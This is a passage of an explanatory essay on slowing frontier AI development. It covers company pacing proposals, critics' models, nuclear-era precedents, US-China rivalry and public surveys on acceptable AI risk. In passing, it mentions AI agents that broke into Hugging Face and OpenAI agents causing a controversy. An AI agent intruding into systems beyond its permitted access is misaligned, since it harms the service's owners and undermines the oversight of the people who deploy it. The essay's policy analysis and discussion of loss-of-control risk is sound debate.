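On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives the need for human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

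They suggested perplexity as a shared measure. To calculate it, researchers give a model a text and record the probability p the model assigns to each word or word fragment that actually comes next. The average of −ln p is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A better model might give each correct word a probability of one in five, for a perplexity of 5.

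Pachocki had published OpenAI's record on this measure the week before. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he considered loss an inadequate basis for a limit. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. A developer that had reached the limit could easily get around it by putting its computing power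 into reinforcement learning, which could make the model much more capable without changing its measured loss.

The exchange was a small success for cooperation, since one company gave up some secrecy and its rival did the same within two weeks. The companies would find it much harder to agree on a numerical limit that would stop either of them from training a model.

### Money, Washington and China

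Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the delay. New shareholders who paid for growth have a reason to oppose slower training, and the company's prospectus describes enormous computing commitments. But *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below their $83 offering price the week before. One morning's price is weak evidence, and investors may have welcomed the delay because they expected it to cost little. Still, the rise suggests that a company can announce a delay of this length without its share price collapsing.

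OpenAI postponed its own share offering. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company.

The White House has been a more direct obstacle to any mandatory slowdown. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. A large lead could equally be a reason to slow down, since it would give American developers more time to work on safety before China caught up.

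Amodei treats the lead as a budget of this kind. In his September essay he wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that long if Chinese developers kept moving at the same speed.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, but the democracies' lead of 6 to 12 months allows one year at most. To get more, they would have to widen their lead or persuade China to slow down too. He wants them to do both, and supports tighter controls on chip exports. American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI safety, as "How states have accepted risks for others, from the atomic bomb to AI" describes, but have not agreed to slow down.

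### Critics who want more

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and supports a much longer slowdown. He welcomes the waiting periods, but his group's model suggests that they would buy little time. Its median estimates are:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
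|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay has an even smaller effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the training run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and all the estimates are very uncertain.

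The AI Futures Project does not expect a year or two to be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Even if Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, and nobody made any progress during the waits, six waits of 14 days would delay that point by only 84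 days.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it against his objections.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gives one argument for continuing. Suppose Anthropic believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first, but only 60% if a rival does. By that estimate, a good outcome becomes less likely if only Anthropic stops.

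That calculation assumes nobody follows Anthropic's example. Suppose instead that a unilateral stop has probability q of leading everyone to slow down, and that a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95% (an invented figure). Stopping is then better if 0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8, which requires q to be above 57%. If Anthropic's work would be no safer than its rivals', stopping would be worthwhile at any q above zero. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is and how likely others are to follow.

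### Critics who suspect self-interest

Other critics object to slowing down at all. David Sacks, a former Trump official, promoted the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries without the same scruples catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow their own development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Berkowitz also saw a strategic motive, since publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen.

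Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge, because its wait and its pretraining delay do not depend on any law. Amodei also proposes rules that would leave his company exposed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to regulate more strictly in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Still, mandatory audits and evaluators could favour established developers, which can spread the cost over far more revenue than a new competitor can. Whether the law became a barrier to competition would depend on details such as which companies it covered.

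Some suspect that the delay is for show. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third reader replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by comparing the new schedule with Anthropic's plans from before it decided to wait.

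### What the companies gave up

A company gives up little by publicly agreeing that the race is too fast. A sacrifice that helps its rivals is better evidence of sincerity, but each of the actions since September has another possible explanation.

| Action | What it may have cost | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse pacing | Very little | Their public endorsements set no length for a delay |
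| OpenAI postpones its share offering | New money from investors | It may also have had financial reasons |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | Research time, at what it calls "a real competitive cost" | Its agents had just caused a public controversy |
| OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss figures | Information useful to rivals | Each gains information about the other |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Slower research after each major model | It can end the experiment whenever it likes |
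| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Better security also protects its lead against theft |

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the strongest evidence that a developer can slow down alone despite close competition. Anthropic planned the delay, and no accident preceded it. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delays are also short enough to fit within the leads that Amodei describes. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but it wants any wait of 60 to 90 days to be required of everyone by law. The basic model of a race predicts this pattern, because the leader in that model takes only as much care as its lead allows.

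Amodei's beliefs could explain the same pattern of short delays even if he had no competitors. He thinks that careful developers can make the risks very small and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. "Who could accept AI risks for the public" discusses whether he and the other company heads are entitled to set the pace for everyone.

January could provide a better test. If Anthropic's security or alignment still falls short of the standard it set, and a rival is about to release a stronger model, Anthropic would give up much more by postponing again than it did the first time. Outsiders could recognise that sacrifice only if they knew the standard and Anthropic let its evaluators report whether the company had met it.

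## How states have accepted risks for others, from the atomic bomb to AI

Amodei and Lifland both want governments to impose limits that no company would accept alone. But governments have rivals too, and during the nuclear arms race they repeatedly endangered people without asking them, though they sometimes held back.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The heat from that fusion might fuse more nitrogen, and the reaction could spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret.

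Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, soon calculated that such a fire was extremely unlikely. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reproduces a 1991 interview in which he said of the idea, "It is such absolute nonsense." Emil Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist later did a fuller analysis. A fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. The three physicists found that the air always lost energy faster than it gained it, even when they exaggerated how easily nitrogen fuses.

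The smallest margin, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, worried them a little. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan includes, notes that it occurred at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any weapon they had in mind. He thinks Bethe later played down how seriously people had taken the question in 1945. The fuller analysis dates from 1946, after the first atomic explosions, although Bethe maintained that the answer was clear before the first test. Teller had another group check the result in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and it reached essentially the same conclusion.

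The best-known figure comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts that Compton said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, but that calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan instead gives the limit as one in three million, and a historian quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Enormous Uncertainties* gives the odds as 3 in 10 million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to an expected 6,900 deaths, while the other two figures each amount to roughly 700 to 800.

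Kent doubts that a meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, because the physicists had compared energy gains and losses, not estimated a probability. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and it was far too large. Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Still, Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure. Compton never corrected Buck's account, although it implied that he had been willing to gamble with everyone's lives.

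The figure is therefore reasonable evidence of how much danger Compton would accept, though poor evidence of how dangerous the test was. He told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The low end of Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI, 10%, is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

Compton's limit was lax by the standard of existing policy on radiation hazards. Kent calculates that to match that policy, physicists running a particle collider would have to keep the chance of destroying the world below about one in a million billion per year, giving no weight to future generations. A bomb that might end a war could justify more risk than a physics experiment, but Compton does not seem to have explained how he chose his limit. Kent recommends that society agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular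 experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in the experiment.

### Continuing after Germany had dropped out

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, The New York Review of Books reports, but the Manhattan Project continued.

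The physicist Joseph Rotblat explains in *Rotblat Account* that he left Los Alamos because his reason for working on the bomb, to deter Hitler from using one, had disappeared. He had also been shaken when General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

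The reason Rotblat heard most often from colleagues who stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Security officials forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues could not consider his argument.

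Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the project began, but not why it continued. According to CERN Courier, people at Los Alamos generally knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, yet few questioned whether to go on. By then the project had other purposes, and possibly a new rival in the Soviet Union. Compton had weighed the danger against a Nazi victory, but Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. By his own reasoning, the acceptable risk should then have been lower, unless defeating Japan quickly or gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union mattered as much as preventing a Nazi victory.

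### The Trinity test

The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), by a Los Alamos historian, describes how the date was chosen for diplomatic reasons. President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and Groves wanted him to know whether the United States had a working bomb.

A storm arrived during the night. If the team had fired the bomb at 4 a.m. as planned, rain could have washed concentrated radioactive fallout onto the surrounding land. If they had postponed the test to another day, Truman would have begun the talks without knowing whether the bomb worked. They waited until about 5:30, when the weather had improved, and accepted some loss of secrecy because more local people might be awake to see the flash.

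The planners had taken the danger to residents seriously. They had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready for an evacuation. They had also prepared two false press releases, one blaming the noise on an exploding ammunition dump and another, for use in an evacuation, adding that the dump had contained gas shells. Three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that he expected no measurable exposure of people outside the area the project controlled.

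He was wrong. Three hours after the explosion, a monitor measured radiation of 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles away, above the doctors' evacuation threshold of 15. A couple named Ratliff lived with their young grandson about a mile from the canyon. Officials had tried to map every home in the area, but did not find this one until the next day. The doctors decided not to evacuate the family for the time being. They later estimated that the Ratliffs had received 49.4 roentgens over six weeks, and noted that rain had probably carried fallout into their drinking water.

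This was below the project's limit of 75 roentgens over two weeks, but the project's safety plan advised its own staff not to accept more than 5 roentgens in a single exposure. The family had not agreed to take any risk, and the newspapers printed the story about the ammunition dump. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, said decades later, "We were just damn lucky." According to Carr, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute reported in 2020 that the doses were too uncertain to firmly estimate how many cancers the test may have caused.

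Asking residents would have exposed the project, and secrecy was its main defence against wartime enemies. But secrecy also kept the Ratliffs from taking simple precautions, such as leaving for a few days or avoiding rainwater.

### Nuclear tests in the open air

Over the next 35 years, five countries carried out more than 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States held some of its largest tests in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it later administered for the United Nations. In 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave for "the good of mankind". They agreed, expecting to return, but the navy had already chosen their atoll and they had little power to refuse.

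On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. They had wrongly assumed that most of the lithium in the bomb would contribute little to the explosion. Fallout landed on 82 people on the nearby atolls of Rongelap and Ailinginae, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate them. It also landed on the 23-man crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but the United States continued testing in the islands until 1958.

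The health effects were uneven. In 2010, researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout would account for about 55% of all cancers among those 82 people, but only about 1.6% among all the Marshall Islanders alive during or soon after the tests. Doses were much smaller farther away. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that fallout gave the average person 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, the peak year, compared with about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources.

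A small dose of radiation can do a lot of harm if everyone receives it. If fallout had given each of the world's three billion people a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, it would have killed about 30,000, but doctors could not have identified which deaths it caused. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people. He assumed that harm is proportional to dose, even at the smallest doses. Researchers still disagree about whether this holds at very low doses, which is one reason estimates of the worldwide death toll from fallout vary so much.

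Governments knew about fallout but considered the tests necessary for their security. Competition made it harder for any of them to stop. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing in late 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States resumed within two weeks, first underground and then, the following April, in the atmosphere.

The three countries signed a treaty in August 1963 banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. By then scientists had found radioactive strontium in children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis had shown both sides how close they could come to war. President Kennedy told Americans that the number of children harmed by fallout might look statistically small, but that "this is not a natural health hazard".

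The treaty allowed underground tests, largely because a ban on them would have been hard to verify. A country could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from outside its rival's borders, but it could mistake a small underground one for an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The treaty removed most of the danger to bystanders without ending the arms race. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing, and did so underground.

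France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere over the Pacific until 1974, and China continued atmospheric testing until 1980. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which told it in 1973 to avoid dropping fallout on their territory while the case continued, but France carried out more tests. People exposed to the fallout could now object through their governments but still had no way to refuse the risk.

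### A pause without an arms race

By comparison, military rivalry in virus research was weak. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread through the air among mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. That summer, federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

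Supporters of the experiments hoped to learn which natural viruses could cause a pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and cause one. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible death toll and got between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory each year. Ron Fouchier, who had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, calculated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

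The government used the pause to commission a study of risks and benefits and an ethical analysis, and to hold public meetings. It ended the pause in December 2017 and began requiring a review before it would fund the riskiest experiments. This process was far more open than Trinity, but the public did not get to decide. Officials approved two such projects in 2018 without announcing it, and the public learned of the approvals from journalists the next year. People in other countries had no say, although a pandemic would have crossed borders.

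Waiting was easier because rivalry was weak. Scientists competed for discoveries and grants, but few people thought that a three-year delay would make the United States lose a war. The government also paid for much of the research, so it could pause that work by withholding money. It has no such control over AI companies that raise hundreds of billions of dollars from investors. The comparison supports the idea that rivalry makes restraint harder, but part of the difference may come from who funds the work.

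### Learning from a few cases

These cases show that governments have imposed risks on people without asking them, that a programme can outlast the threat that prompted it, and that rivals can agree to stop part of a race. There are too few cases to show how often these things happen, and they were not chosen at random.

Famous cases may make states seem less restrained than they are, because a weapon that a government decides against may leave little record. Teller proposed a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as the largest ever tested, but nobody built it. Most of the roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered never produced a weapon. In some cases the reason was cost or a change of government, so not all of these examples are evidence of concern for other people.

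For the worst risks, the bias runs in the opposite direction. No historian could describe a test that had destroyed humanity, so every account of such a gamble comes from people who survived it. We can judge whether Trinity's planners took enough care from their calculations, but not from the fact that the test did not ignite the atmosphere, because Bethe's conclusion would have been well founded even if nobody had fired the bomb.

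By 1945 physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but AI researchers have no equivalent calculation for the chance of losing control of AI. AI also differs from the bomb in that private companies lead its development and earn money from it long before it could decide a war.

### Whether the United States and China want the same thing

American leaders often describe AI as a contest that one country will win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that the White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow rivals.

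China's public statements put more emphasis on using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for spreading the technology through industry and public services. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said he wants to build artificial general intelligence, but that does not prove that the government shares his goal. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He finds that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which could benefit from looser rules.

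China's public behaviour is weak evidence of its intentions, since a government that wanted to win such a race might hide it. The United States did not announce the Manhattan Project in 1942. But large data centres are harder to hide than a physics laboratory, and a government in a hurry would probably need many of them.

Chinese officials face the same difficulty in judging the United States. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated a private company's achievement as an extension of American state power. A race between American companies could therefore look to Beijing like a national programme, even if the White House had little control over it.

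### The case for staying ahead

The Manhattan Project helps explain why people want to stay ahead of rivals. In 1942 American leaders could not be sure that Germany would fail to build a bomb. If they had held back and Germany had succeeded, Hitler could have had the only atomic weapons in the world. People who distrust the Chinese government make a similar argument about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner fears that it could allow a dictatorship to last indefinitely. He wants the United States to have a lead so that it has time for safety work, can negotiate from strength, and can eventually oversee international safety rules.

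This argument can apply even if China is not racing now. If China could start later and catch up quickly, a government might want a lead as insurance. People who make the argument need only believe that a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one, not that American officials are especially wise.

The argument is weaker if the lead cannot achieve what its supporters want. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing creates three dangers: a rival could win, the competition could cause a war, or both countries could lose control of AI. They fear that American talk of a race will draw China into one, which would increase the first danger.

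Governments cannot measure what a rival's AI can do as easily as they can count its missiles, so war could break out with both sides expecting to win. AI might also help one country find the other's nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles. Even a false belief that this was about to happen could tempt a government to attack first. Rendall and colleagues add that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which raises the stakes in a territory the two countries might already fight over.

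There are good reasons to doubt that either country would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from superintelligent AI. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and leaders who saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk.

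The country that won the race for the atomic bomb could control the weapon. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the first country to build it would only make a disaster happen sooner. A government may still race if it thinks losing control is very unlikely, as "Formal models of racing and safety" explains.

Rendall and colleagues see a chance for countries to cooperate, because none gains when its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Countries could share methods for controlling AI in the same way, without first agreeing to slow down. This would be easiest for research that makes AI safer without making it more capable. Governments may hesitate to share a method that also makes AI agents more reliable, since it could strengthen a rival's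 army.

### Reassuring a rival

A country that stays ahead could try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest call this "restraint", by which they mean that the United States would make a believable promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, not that it would slow down. They aim to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely.

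The promise is hard to believe because AI could change both what the United States can do and who makes its decisions. A government that depends on trade and allies has reasons to keep its word, but those reasons would weaken if AI freed it from that dependence. A new president might also have different aims, or the same president might become more aggressive once domination looked easy.

Expensive gestures do not solve this problem. Suppose the United States spent $100 billion on a joint project with China to show goodwill. A government that secretly planned to dominate China would be just as willing to pay, because it would gain even more from avoiding an attack until it was ready. Patell and Guest think penalties for breaking the promise could work better. For example, the United States could place valuable assets in escrow and agree to lose them if it broke its word, but the penalty would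 have to outweigh the gains from dominating the world.

The most reassuring option would be to make domination technically impossible, for instance by building AI systems that could not help with it or would always refuse. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. China would also have to verify that the United States had no secret systems without the safeguard. Even a system that refused to design weapons could produce scientific discoveries that helped someone else design them.

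The United States may not need to reassure China completely. China has reason to attack only if it thinks that AI can give a country decisive power, that the United States will gain this power, and that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders consider each of these 50% likely, given the ones before it. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If American promises reduced the last probability to 20%, the total would fall to 5%. That could prevent an attack if Chinese leaders would risk nuclear war only to avoid a danger above 10%.

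These promises would protect China from the United States, but they would do nothing about AI that neither country could control, and a government could keep them all while still racing.

### What the 2026 summits produced

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could keep one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack. It would work only if each side quickly admitted its own failures, which is hard for governments that compete for prestige and military advantage.

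Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

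Patell and Guest would call an unwritten assurance of this kind "cheap talk", because a government loses little by giving it or breaking it. They still see some value in repeated talks, which can reveal changes in a rival's intentions and help lead to stronger agreements. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 statement, as Bessent described it, extends this principle to military decisions in general.

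Human control over military decisions would reduce one of the dangers of war that Rendall and colleagues describe, but it would not limit how capable either country's AI becomes. It would also be much harder to verify than the 1963 treaty. Other countries can detect traces of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but they could not tell from abroad whether an officer thought over an AI system's recommendation to fire or approved it without reading it.

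## Surveys and citizens' panels on acceptable AI risk

The governments that discussed AI in Shenzhen rule about 1.7 billion people, and their decisions could affect everyone else. Surveys give some idea of what these people want, but worrying about AI, supporting a slowdown and being willing to accept a particular level of risk are separate things. Someone may fear AI and still want its benefits soon, or want a slowdown without having any limit on risk in mind.

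### Worry and support for slowing down

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, and 64% said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, while 8% said too slowly. "Too quickly" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The overall share was already 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), so most Americans held this view before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Amodei called for a slowdown.

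In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Given four options, 30% said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many also see potential benefits in AI. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

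Few voters treat the danger as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken around the start of June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some may doubt that politicians can help, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. Others may only half believe their answer about extinction.

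Political loyalty also seems to affect how worried people are about AI. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so new evidence alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

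### How much danger people would accept

Pollsters rarely ask for a numerical limit. Researchers at the University of Queensland did so in a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, which Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, summarises:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight.
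- Half would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Most would support a delay of 50 years.

These answers are not consistent with a single limit on acceptable risk. A 1% risk is 300,000 times the risk of taking a flight, so anyone who insists that AI be as safe as flying should reject it. Yet only half rejected it when the researchers described large benefits. The rest accepted some risk or may have been unsure.

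The half who refused were not simply maximising their own expected lifespan. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone takes away 0.4 years on average, while a 99% chance of 20 extra years adds 19.8. Those who refused may have doubted the promised benefits, cared about other people or future generations, or objected to anyone gambling with humanity at all. Each reason would call for a different response from a developer, but the percentages do not distinguish between them.

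Noetel argues that the danger from AI is at least 4,000 times what the public expects, and compares it to five airliners crashing every day. The comparison helps people picture the size of the risk, but it treats a catastrophe that may never happen as a steady series of accidents. It also leaves out that an airline can learn from each crash, while humanity might not survive its first AI catastrophe.

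Governments have not asked the public to set a limit on acceptable AI risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems, finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly determined an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 0% on whether the company had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

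The idea of asking the public about acceptable risk is old. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, held that risk analysis had to consider public attitudes and values. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses his work to argue that nobody can say whether AI is safe enough until society has decided how much risk it will accept for what benefit.

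### What experts and developers expect

Several people who build AI put the danger far above 1%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%. New Humanist reported in 2025, however, that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has put the risk below that of an asteroid strike.

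The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers from 2,778 people in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. AI has advanced a lot since then, so their answers may be out of date.

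*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports estimates that experts gave in late 2025. They thought 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. They ranked competitive dynamics among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm. But their definition of catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005, so these estimates are compatible with a low chance of extinction.

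Not all AI experts are experts in AI's dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Learning about safety research may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to study it.

### How wording and samples move the figures

The share of Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled called this somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That is about twice the 27% in the poll that Jain describes, although the two polls were taken at different times. Many people accept the danger when a pollster suggests it but do not think of it themselves. When an older survey asked people to name possible causes of extinction by 2100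 in their own words, only about 7% of Americans mentioned AI, Rethink Priorities reports.

Survey results also depend on the answers offered. Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* describes an Australian survey in which 36% of people chose strict rules for AI when the options were minimal, balanced or strict. When there were only two options, 69% chose strict rules, so a politician could honestly quote either figure. Most of the people who favoured balanced rules evidently preferred strict rules to the alternative.

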